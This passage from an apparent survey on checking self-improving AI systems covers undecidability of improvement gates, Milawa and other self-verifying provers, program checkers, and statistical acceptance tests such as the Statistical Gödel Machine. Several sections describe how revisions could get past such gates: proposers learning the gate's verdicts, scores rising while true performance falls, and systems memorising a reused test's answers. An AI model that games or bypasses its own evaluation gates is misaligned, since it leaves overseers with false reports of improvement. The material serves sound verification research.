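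Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to write q, but q still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective, because a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. Moser and colleagues therefore hold that secrecy defends against a particular attacker but the general guarantee is still false. Someone who cares only about the revisions a system actually proposes might reasonably accept that limited defence.

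Adding memory to a gate doesn't help, because for every state of that memory there is a candidate the gate misjudges. The theorems concern fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but a person wouldn't necessarily recognise every improvement either.

### Bounded tests and a falling score

Moser and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how long programs can run. A program's bounded score is 1 if it prints 1 within T steps, and otherwise 0. The searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It runs p and then each proposal for up to T steps, and picks the first proposal with a higher bounded score than p. This procedure always halts and only picks proposals that raise the bounded score. If every proposal is generated in time, it also finds an improvement whenever there is one among them.

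The earlier trick fails because the searcher may run programs for T steps, so a candidate that runs the searcher takes more than T steps and scores 0. The limits can vary, since the searcher can calculate them from p and the proposal generator's code, as long as it sets them before it starts testing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* avoids Rice's theorem in a similar way, by judging a change only on its behaviour in a simulation of limited length.

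The guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that raises this score at every step while the true score falls. The table shows a version of this chain with ten tasks. The measured (bounded) score counts the tasks that a program gets right before the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it would eventually get right.

| Version | Right, in time | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
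|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and drops another. A gate that compares measured scores accepts all five updates, and the final program can do half as many tasks as the original. None of the programs contains the gate's code or is designed to deceive it. Testing only version 5 would reveal nothing wrong with the measurement, because that version's two scores are equal.

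Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. Whether losing those tasks matters depends on what the program is for. If nobody will ever wait longer than the original limit, the measured score is the relevant one, and version 5 is the best.

This kind of decline can't continue indefinitely. Every task completed in time is also completed eventually, so the true score is never below the measured score. Once the two are equal, as in version 5, the measured score can't rise unless the true score rises too.

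### Does certified safety exclude generality?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that an algorithm can certify that a self-modifying system will stay safe only if the system eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general. His argument uses these definitions:

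- A safety property is a set of functions. A program is safe if the function it computes belongs to the set.
- A transition operator turns each program into the program it becomes after one step of self-modification. What the new program computes may depend only on what the old one computed, not on how its code was written.
- The operator is disruptive if it makes at least one safe program unsafe, and if a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the step.
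- A system is static once the function it computes no longer changes.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the operator is disruptive, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the step leaves its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem. He also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next step, and that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually becomes static.

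The first conclusion doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the operator deletes all of a program's answers except its answer to the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" will be right about all of them. No algorithm can decide here whether the program was safe to begin with, but the conclusion assumes we already know this.

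A different example shows what goes wrong with the second conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to question 0. At each step, the operator replaces the answer to question 0 with the program's answer to question 1, leaves the answer to question 1 alone, and adds 1 to every other answer. This operator fits all the definitions. It also makes the first conclusion true, because whether a safe program stays safe depends on its answer to question 1, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. But if a program starts by answering 0 to every question, its answers to questions 0 and 1 will always be 0, while all its other answers change at every step. This system therefore provably stays safe, yet it never becomes static.

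The second conclusion therefore rests on confusing "no single procedure works for all programs" with "no procedure works for this program". Undecidability can't be a property of a single case, because for any one program, either the procedure that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct, though we may not know which. Showing that nobody can certify a particular system would require a different kind of argument, such as a proof that its safety is independent of the theory we are using.

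A static system doesn't have to be narrow, either. A fixed program can run any other program someone gives it. It can also learn, because its answers can depend on all its past inputs, even though the rule that maps those inputs to answers never changes.

The paper's other arguments have similar limits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) had proposed using only machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can check any single finite machine exhaustively, given enough time, but objects that this doesn't extend to all finite machines. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in ordinary logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. But we can still prove some statements of this kind, such as that every finite queue has a last person.

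He also shows that if a verifier looks only at a finite set of answers, a system can get all of those right and others wrong, however often it changes. But a verifier can also read the code. For example, reading the program "print 0" is enough to know its answer to every question. He argues further that a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will always have blind spots, while an equally capable one will need a supervisor of its own. But Milawa's first checker verified a more powerful one by checking a proof.

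Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. He accepts that his theorem may no longer apply if a system can make only a fixed set of permitted changes, though this restriction would somewhat limit its ability to improve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more modest claim that solving narrow problems under restricted conditions doesn't establish a general guarantee, and the theorems support this claim.

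### What a sound gate can still accept

A gate can be sound and useful if it may reject revisions it can't judge. For the ten tasks above, a gate could count every task the old version didn't finish in time as a success, and every task the new version didn't finish as a failure. If the new version came out ahead, its true score would have to be higher than the old version's. This gate would reject all five updates in the chain. It would also reject some real improvements. If the old version ran forever on all ten tasks, the gate would count all ten as successes and reject every replacement, however good.

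Programmers already use tools that work on this principle. A termination prover searches for a proof that a given program halts, often by looking for a quantity that falls with every step and can't go below zero. It returns "unknown" if it finds no proof either way. Such tools have proved that moderately large programs halt, including Windows device drivers, although no tool can settle the question for every program.

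*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a sound gate for small changes to a neural network. If changing the network's parameters by a distance d can alter its behaviour by at most L × d, and the present version is at least a margin m away from unsafe behaviour, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. On GPT-2, a small language model, such a gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes, and it couldn't accept an unsafe one as long as the estimate of L was right. Passing the gate shows that a change is safe, but not that it is an improvement.

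Another kind of gate accepts a revision only when it has a proof that the revision scores higher. If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose p searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) and prints 1 if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1, while q simply prints 1. If PA is consistent, p never prints anything, so q is a strict improvement. But proving this amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent, so a gate that requires a proof in PA has to reject q. A gate that required only a proof that q is no worse than p could accept it immediately, because no program can score higher than 1.

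## Checking a revision with a small fixed checker

When a gate accepts only proved revisions, the system that proposes a revision can look for the proof by any method, even an unreliable one, because the gate checks the result. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,633 needs 24 divisions if they try each prime in turn, but someone who is given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer and that a simpler procedure can check. Some answers have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a chess move is the best one available.

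### Checking an answer without working it out

For some problems, the answer needs no extra evidence. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them. Suppose a program claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker then does the following:

1. It makes a column r of n random numbers, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
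2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two final columns are the same.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The checker misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the ith. If the other entries of r are fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

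For example, suppose C has two rows and two columns, and its only error is a 51 in the bottom right corner that should be a 50. The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't. Twenty trials with fresh random numbers have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of missing it. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty trials take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

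The bound holds for every wrong product, including one that somebody designed to get past the checker, as long as they didn't know the random numbers in advance. If they knew r would be (1, 0), they could put any numbers in the second column of C without affecting the check.

### Questioning an untrusted program

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave a general definition of such checkers. A checker receives a program P, an input x and P's answer, and it may ask P further questions. It has to meet two conditions, apart from a small chance of error that more trials can reduce:

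- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer.
- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P gives the right answer on x but a wrong answer on some other input, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also want the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem. Otherwise the checker could be a second program for the same task, perhaps with the same bugs.

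Their best-known example concerns networks of points and links. Two networks have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose P reports that networks G and H have different structures. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the shuffled network has the same structure as G, without revealing which network it chose. If G and H have different structures, a correct P will answer yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin toss, so P's answer has only a one-half chance of matching it. Twenty rounds will then almost certainly produce a mismatch, which shows that P is faulty.

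If P classifies the structures as the same, the checker uses P to pair up the points of the two networks. It marks one point in each network, runs P to test whether the marked networks still have the same structure, and continues until it has paired all the points. It then checks the pairing link by link. If P's outputs don't lead to a correct pairing, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

This checker tests P on questions whose correct answers are set by the checker's own coin toss, so it avoids Reid's objection that it is hopeless to ask a man whether he is honest. Roxanne could not test her fuel gauge this way because she did not already know what it should read. A research grant summary on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

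The guarantee covers only one answer at a time, but a system that can check every answer from a revision M′ can use M′ without knowing how reliable M′ is. The system also doesn't have to judge the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which no gate can always do correctly. However, each kind of problem needs its own checker, and many problems don't have one.

For mathematical questions in general, the certificate is a proof. Davis and Myreen note that many automated solvers now write out proofs for a separate program to check. The solver can then be a huge program running on many machines, and its bugs don't matter as long as the checker is right. But the solver has to write out every proof in full and the checker has to go through it, which can take far too long. Milawa avoids this by verifying each new method of proof once, so that it can use the method afterwards without writing out the details.

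### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa's trusted core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp, a programming language. It starts with a proof checker called Level 1. *A "Self-Verifying" Theorem Prover* (Davis and Moore, 2009) lists its rules, including five for "not" and "or" and others for induction and recursive definitions. The axioms cover equality and basic facts about Lisp, for example that the first member of the pair (x, y) is x.

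The kernel can check a theorem, add either of two kinds of definition, or switch to a new proof checker. Davis wanted to switch to a full theorem prover, but a Level 1 proof that this prover was faithful would have been overwhelmingly large. He therefore introduced ten new checkers, Levels 2 to 11, and used each one to verify the next.

Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts. One of them goes from "A or B" to "B or A", which takes a little work in Level 1:

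1. A or B. (This is given.)
2. Not-A or A. (Level 1 accepts this for any A.)
3. B or A. (From "A or B" and "not-A or C", Level 1 allows "B or C". Here C is A.)

For each shortcut, Davis wrote a function that expands it into Level 1 steps. He then proved that the function always produces a well-formed proof with the right conclusion, and that Level 1 accepts this proof if it accepts the proofs of the premises. It follows that these functions can expand a whole Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof. Davis's proof for Level 2 contains 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. Until it worked, he had seriously doubted whether such a proof was practical.

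Later levels add equality, reasoning by cases, and rewriting, which replaces expressions with equal ones. To verify the fast rewriting program, Davis wrote a slow version that records each step in enough detail to produce a proof. He then proved that the fast version, which keeps no record, always gets the same results. Level 11 can carry out a sequence of proof-search procedures as a single step.

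Davis and Myreen compare the levels on one theorem about evaluating expressions. An attempt to write a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Checking the Level 2 proof took almost nine hours, the Level 7 proof 31 minutes and the Level 11 proof less than three minutes. The complete sequence of switches requires 13,563 theorems and 8.4 GB of proofs. Davis's project page, *Milawa*, has instructions for getting the program and checking its proofs.

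### Why faithfulness is enough

Before each switch, the kernel requires a proof of the fidelity claim. Writing □<sub>1</sub> for "Level 1 proves" and □<sub>new</sub> for "the new checker proves", the claim is

□<sub>new</sub>P → □<sub>1</sub>P.

Both sides are about whether a proof exists, so Davis could prove the claim by showing how to turn one kind of proof into the other. A claim about truth, □<sub>new</sub>P → P, would be much harder to prove. The new checkers also accept Level 1 proofs, so it would imply □<sub>1</sub>P → P. By Löb's theorem, Level 1 can prove this only when it already proves P.

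Part of the difficulty remains. If Level 2 accepts a proof of P, the fidelity claim gives only □<sub>1</sub>P, but the kernel's program adds P itself to its list of theorems, a step that is not derived in the kernel's logic. The step is safe if the core is sound, because then a Level 1 proof of P exists and P is true.

This wouldn't be safe if the core were merely consistent. Suppose a kernel like Milawa's used PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is but proves its own inconsistency. This theory therefore proves that every statement is provable in it. The kernel could then prove the fidelity claim for any new checker, even one that accepts 0 = 1, and would switch to it.

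Someone therefore has to establish the soundness of the core by other means. Davis and Myreen did this for Milawa in HOL4, which uses a stronger logic than Milawa's, and their proof covers the switch command. The fidelity claim concerns the checker's definition, but the kernel runs compiled code, so they also had to deal with the difference between the two. Milawa's logic is close enough to Lisp that one definition can serve as both the logical definition and the program, and the kernel doesn't let users redefine the kernel's functions.

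### Other provers that verify themselves

Gödel's theorem means that a full proof of soundness or consistency must use a stronger theory or an extra assumption. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) compares several projects that have attempted similar proofs and differ in what they prove and assume.

| System | Result | Where people proved it | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | It prints only true theorems | HOL4 | None |
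| HOL Light | Its logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity | HOL Light | None |
| HOL Light | Its full logic is consistent | HOL Light | A stronger axiom of infinity |
| Candle | It produces only valid theorems | HOL4 | A large enough universe of sets exists |
| MetaCoq | A checker for much of Coq is correct | Coq | Coq's calculations always end |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of a checker for Lean are correct | Lean | Some unproved properties of Lean's rules |

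HOL Light is a theorem prover with a kernel of only about 400 lines. In 2006 John Harrison used it to prove two consistency results about its own logic, which HOL4 shares. The first shows that the logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses that axiom, which states that an infinite set exists, to construct a model of the weaker logic. The second shows that the full logic is consistent, but to prove it Harrison had to add an axiom that provides larger infinite sets. He also modelled the kernel's code, except for the part that handles definitions, but his proofs didn't extend to the compiler or the running program.

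Ramana Kumar, Myreen and others later filled these gaps. Davis and Myreen described the work as unfinished in 2015, but in 2022 the developers presented Candle, a copy of HOL Light they had verified down to the machine code. Candle's logic is as strong as HOL4's, so the proof must assume that a suitable universe of sets exists. Milawa's proof doesn't need this assumption because Milawa's logic is much weaker.

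Coq, now called Rocq, treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so its kernel is a type checker. MetaCoq is a verified version of that type checker, written in Coq. Its correctness proof assumes that calculations in Coq always end. Coq can't be expected to prove this, because a proof would imply that Coq is consistent. The project also took the part of the kernel that checks recursive definitions as given, although bugs there had made Coq unsound in the past. In 2024 MetaCoq still couldn't check Coq's standard library, because it lacked some features the library uses.

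Lean, a similar system, shows why a good record isn't enough. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, and in 2019 Carneiro proved on paper that its logic is consistent if certain strong versions of set theory are. Lean 4 then added features to the kernel, which introduced some soundness bugs and meant the paper proof no longer fully applied. Carneiro has also found an error in part of his earlier work. He can still prove consistency another way, but some properties he needs to verify the type checker are conjectures again.

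Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a second type checker for Lean 4, written in Lean itself. It checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel. In a later version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro reports proofs that parts of the checker are correct, and says the work has exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The largest remaining gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which Lean uses to define types such as numbers and lists. In a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) described large parts of the type checker as verified, but said that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean is sound.

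Lean's users can check results with a second kernel without waiting for that proof. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several kernels, including the original in C++, two in Rust and Lean4Lean. According to the presentation, a disagreement between kernels can reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. Agreement is less informative if the kernels share bugs, and Lean4Lean follows the C++ code so closely that it reproduces most of the bugs Carneiro has found. Carneiro sees an advantage in this similarity, because verifying Lean4Lean also provides evidence about the original.

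### Changes that carry proofs

These projects verify proof checkers, but the same approach could apply to other programs that modify themselves. In a reflective programming language, a program can inspect and change the interpreter that runs it. Researchers built several such languages in the 1980s and 1990s, but found it very hard to prove anything about programs written in them, because changing the interpreter can change what every other line means.

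*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes allowing such changes only when they come with a proof. A person, language model or search program proposes a change and supplies evidence that the change meets a stated policy. A small gate checks the evidence, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

Amin has built a working example, a tower of interpreters in which a program runs on one interpreter, which runs on another, and so on. A program can replace the rule that its interpreter uses to apply functions. The gate requires a proof in Lean that the new rule is a conservative extension, which roughly means that expressions that already had a value keep it. Amin describes two proposals:

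- The first makes a number act as a function that multiplies. The expression (2 3 4), which applies 2 to 3 and 4, then has the value 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The gate accepts this change.
- The second doubles every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) would become 6. No proof that this is a conservative extension exists, and the gate rejects it.

If every change meets this policy, so does any sequence of changes. A policy like this would have stopped the chain of updates in which each new version gave up one slow task. The policy can also change, but only through another gate one level up the tower. The kernel that checks the proofs stays fixed.

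Unlike Milawa's fidelity claim, Amin's policy allows new answers where the old system had none, but it doesn't require those answers to be good. A rule that made numbers add, so that (2 3 4) evaluated to 9, should pass just as easily. The policy also protects old answers even when they are wrong. If the original interpreter had a bug that gave 4 for (+ 1 2), the gate would have to reject the correction.

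So far this is a demonstration on a small language. Amin gives no figures for how often a language model can supply the required proof for a useful change. Amin also does not establish which combinations of system and gate can work.

### What people still have to trust

A small checker needs other software to run it. Davis and Myreen point out that the source code of a typical Lisp or OCaml system takes up 15 to 50 MB, while the critical part of a theorem prover may be only a few thousand lines. They wrote a simpler Lisp system to run Milawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Altogether, Milawa and this system took about four person-years. Even so, they list several things that a sceptic could still doubt:

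- HOL4, which checked their proof, and the compiler, operating system and hardware it used
- their model of the processor, which they tested only informally, and the physical processor itself
- the operating system that runs Milawa, which handles its input and output and protects it from other programs
- their definitions, such as what it means for a statement in Milawa's logic to be true.

The verification found no way for Milawa to prove a falsehood, but it uncovered two minor bugs. Both appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation, where many careful readers had missed them. One let the kernel accept badly formed definitions as axioms.

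A checker also can't help if a program can bypass it. Lean lets users write code that extends the system, and malicious or faulty code could add a "theorem" without sending it to the kernel. A separate program, lean4checker, guards against this by rechecking the finished files with the kernel.

Finally, a certificate covers only the properties stated in the specification. Davis and Myreen's theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message at any time, so a program that always stopped immediately would also satisfy it. They had to run Milawa through all its levels to show that it does more than that. The Lean presentation gives a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but a compressor that never made a file smaller could also satisfy it.

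Milawa's specification works well because "Level 1 could also prove this" has an exact definition. Specifying what a revised language model should do is much harder. A developer might want the new model to answer medical questions correctly more often than the old one, but a proof checker can't use that requirement without a formal definition of a correct answer and of the questions people will ask.

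## Statistical evidence that a revision is better

A developer who can't define "a correct medical answer" for a proof checker can still test the old and new models on medical questions that doctors have answered, and count how many each gets right. The claim that the new model is "more reliable" then covers a stated range of questions, and evidence can support or undermine it. The answer key must come from a source other than the two models, and some chance of error always remains.

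### Testing one revision

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines improvement using a fixed distribution of questions and a rule that scores each answer between 0 and 1. U(M) is the average score that method M would get on questions from this distribution. A revision M′ is an improvement if μ = U(M′) − U(M) is greater than zero. A test is meant to rule out μ ≤ 0, so accepting a revision that makes no difference also counts as an error.

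In the earlier example, exactly one method is right on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and on 70 of these it is M′. If M′ were no better than M, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the right one on each of the 100. A fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of landing heads 70 or more times, so this is strong evidence for M′. A split of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads 55 or more times in 18% of such trials.

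This calculation is valid only if M′ is final before anyone draws the questions. Otherwise the developer, or the system itself, may have chosen M′ because it happens to do well on those questions. If a trained model passes, that model is better on such questions, but its training recipe might still produce a worse model next time. Testing the recipe requires comparing several fresh training runs of both the old and the new recipe.

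### Why the same test eventually fails

A gate that tests every revision at the 5% level gives a worthless revision a 5% chance of passing. If the system proposes 20 worthless revisions, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 such revisions, it is over 99%.

Reusing the same questions weakens the evidence further, because the system can learn from its scores. Suppose the test has 1,000 fixed yes-or-no questions. The system can change its answer to the first question, keep the change if its score rises, and then move on to the second. After at most 1,000 revisions it will score 100% without having improved on any other question, and it might even have got worse at the others. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat, since any search guided by the score will tend to learn some of the test's answers.

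### An error budget for all attempts

The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the original Gödel machine's proof of higher utility with a statistical test, and limits the total risk over all its tests. The designers choose an error budget δ, such as 5%, for the system's whole life. The kth attempt may use

α<sub>k</sub> = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With a 5% budget, the first test has a 2.5% chance of accepting a worthless revision, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these levels never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are.

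Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The system proposes revisions and may screen them cheaply on development questions.
2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the present method, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It records α<sub>k</sub> as spent before it sees any results.
4. It compares the two methods on new random questions and switches only if the revision passes at level α<sub>k</sub>.
5. It logs the result and continues from whichever method is now in place.

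Failed and interrupted attempts also use up the budget. If they didn't, the system could keep retrying a bad revision until it got lucky.

Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a revision that isn't an improvement is at most δ. At each attempt k, the test accepts such a revision with probability at most α<sub>k</sub>, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of making this error at least once is therefore at most the sum of the α<sub>k</sub>, which is at most δ. The attempts needn't be independent, so the system can use all its earlier results to choose the next revision. If the score and the range of questions never change, there is at least a 95% chance that U never falls. The guarantee is useful only if the test can still accept good revisions.

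One version of the test lets the system stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test needs a fixed number of questions, because repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look good leads to more errors. This version works like betting on M′, starting with $1 and staking 20% of the money on each question. The money grows by 20% if only M′ is right, shrinks by 20% if only M is right, and otherwise stays the same. If M′ is no better than M, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. The gate accepts M′ when the money reaches $40 on the first attempt, which takes at least 21 wins, or $2,200 on the tenth, which takes at least 43.

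### The protected layer

The theorem assumes that the gate carries out the stated test. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the access to test questions, the test code and the budget record in a "protected verification layer" that revisions can't alter or bypass. The system may change its model, its training procedure or its code for doing tasks, but not the rules for judging those changes.

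*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a working system with a similar division. The agent can rewrite the software around its language model but can't modify any of the safeguards, which include isolated environments for running code and a scan for attempts to get the answers without doing the task.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small numerical problem. The system estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals, and its score is the share of estimates that fall within a set tolerance. It starts with 16 intervals, and each revision moves one or two steps up or down a list of seven settings, from 8 to 64 intervals. Because there are few settings, they could work out exactly which revisions were improvements. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds at each of two tolerances.

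Screening compared the two settings on eight randomly chosen curves. One policy accepted any revision that did better in screening. Two others tested those revisions further on up to 1,024 randomly drawn curves. One of these used a separate 5% level for each test, and the other shared a single 5% level across all its tests.

| Tolerance | Policy | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
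|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5% tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate 5% tests | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shared 5% budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

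At the looser tolerance of 0.001, screening alone accepted a non-improvement in 76.5% of runs, and in each of those runs it accepted a change that lowered the score. The shared budget prevented this, but it took about nine times as many comparisons and raised the final score by less than two points over screening alone. At the tighter tolerance, screening made no errors, presumably because the better setting got every curve right that the worse one did. Separate tests did as well as the shared budget at both tolerances with fewer comparisons, so this experiment supports confirming revisions but not sharing a budget.

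In a second set of simulations, with made-up gains and losses, the shared budget did reduce errors. With it, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs accepted a revision that was not an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of revisions that had no effect, and it also rejected more good revisions. When even the largest available gains were modest, it accepted 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests. If useless changes do no harm, separate tests were the better choice here.

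Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. They trained it on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and then trained three copies further with different learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step. The system picked the copy that did best on development images and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images. The new model alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the new model.

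The system then trained three copies of the accepted model. The best copy scored 0.4 points higher than that model on the development images, but in the 25,000 draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 images not used in these decisions, the original model scored 65.4%, and the accepted and rejected models both scored 77.4%. Both decisions seem to have been correct, but two are too few to show how often the gate makes errors.

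### What it costs to detect a small gain

Suppose the test should accept a true gain of μ with a probability of at least 1 − β. For a simple test with a fixed number of questions n, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α<sub>k</sub>) + √ln(1/β)]².

For a gain of 2 percentage points, μ is 0.02 and 2/μ² is 5,000. A 90% chance of acceptance means β is 0.1, and a 5% total budget sets α<sub>1</sub> to 0.025. The two square roots are then about 1.92 and 1.52. The square of their sum is about 11.8, and multiplying this by 5,000 gives roughly 59,000 questions.

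| Attempt | Level α<sub>k</sub> | Questions for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | about 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | about 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | about 126,000 |

The evidence required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α<sub>k</sub>, so the number of attempts matters much less than the size of the gain. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the first figure to about 236,000, so a system that has already made the easy improvements will need far more evidence for the next, smaller one.

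These figures are sufficient but often much higher than necessary, because the formula allows for the two methods differing on every question. Suppose M′ alone is right on 6% of the questions and M alone is right on 4%. The coin-toss test would then need fewer than 3,000 questions on the first attempt to have a 90% chance of detecting the same 2-point gain. People would have to check answers only where the methods disagree, which is fewer than 300 questions if the answers are all yes or no.

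A lifetime budget may eventually stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if every attempt uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, this system will accept only finitely many revisions, even if there are always real improvements left to find. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting revisions. Allowing more comparisons per attempt over time may avoid the problem.

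### Reusing a test safely

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a system can reuse the same questions if there is a limit on how flexible its models can become. They measure this flexibility, or capacity, by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions on which the available models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

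In their example, a system classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Polynomials of degree d can produce any pattern of answers for d + 1 different numbers. If the system may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually match any finite set of answers, including random ones.

Wang and colleagues' main theorem is about guarantees that, with enough data, a learner will get close to the best available model whatever the distribution of questions. A self-modifying system can have such a guarantee if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has bounded capacity.

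Their Two-Gate rule accepts a revision only if it meets two conditions:

- Its error rate on the validation questions is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old model's.
- It belongs to a family of models, fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, every model in the family has a measured error rate within ε of its true one. The measured rate may be up to ε too low for the new model and up to ε too high for the old one. The margin of 2ε covers both, so the true error rate falls by at least τ.

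Because ε covers every model in the family, the system can test any number of revisions on the same questions, provided nobody uses those questions to choose the family or the thresholds. For a family with capacity K and a test of n questions, ε is roughly √(K/n), ignoring constants and a term for the confidence level. The system that copied the answer key one question at a time would fail this test. Storing any possible set of answers to 1,000 questions takes a capacity of at least 1,000, so ε would be about 1 and no revision could beat the margin. With a capacity of 100 and a million questions, ε would be about 1 percentage point.

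The rule is hard to apply to large neural networks, whose capacity is so high that the margin would usually be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often do much better in practice than worst-case theory predicts. A system without a cap loses this kind of guarantee, but their theorem doesn't imply that it will fail. For a language model, testing each revision on fresh questions seems more practical.

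### Small losses that add up

Some approval rules also accept revisions that are slightly worse in one respect if they are better in another, and these small losses can add up. Drug researchers call this danger "bio-creep". If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved, a long series of approvals can end with a much worse drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same danger in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, for software that the US Food and Drug Administration might allow manufacturers to update under rules agreed in advance.

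In one simulation, a diagnostic program has two scores: the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which score falls. The approval rule allows one score to fall by up to 5 points if the other improves. After 20 such updates, both scores would be 12.5 points lower. The scores drifted down in this way when the gate compared each update only with the latest approved version.

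Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. As old tests leave the window, their share of the error budget becomes available again, so later tests don't become ever stricter. The drawback is that the limit applies to each window, not to the system's whole life. In their simulations, the method largely prevented bio-creep without blocking many good updates.

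The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this drift in its chosen score by requiring every revision to beat the current method. It can still accept revisions that cause losses the score doesn't measure, as in the earlier chain of updates, where each update sped up one slow task and dropped another.

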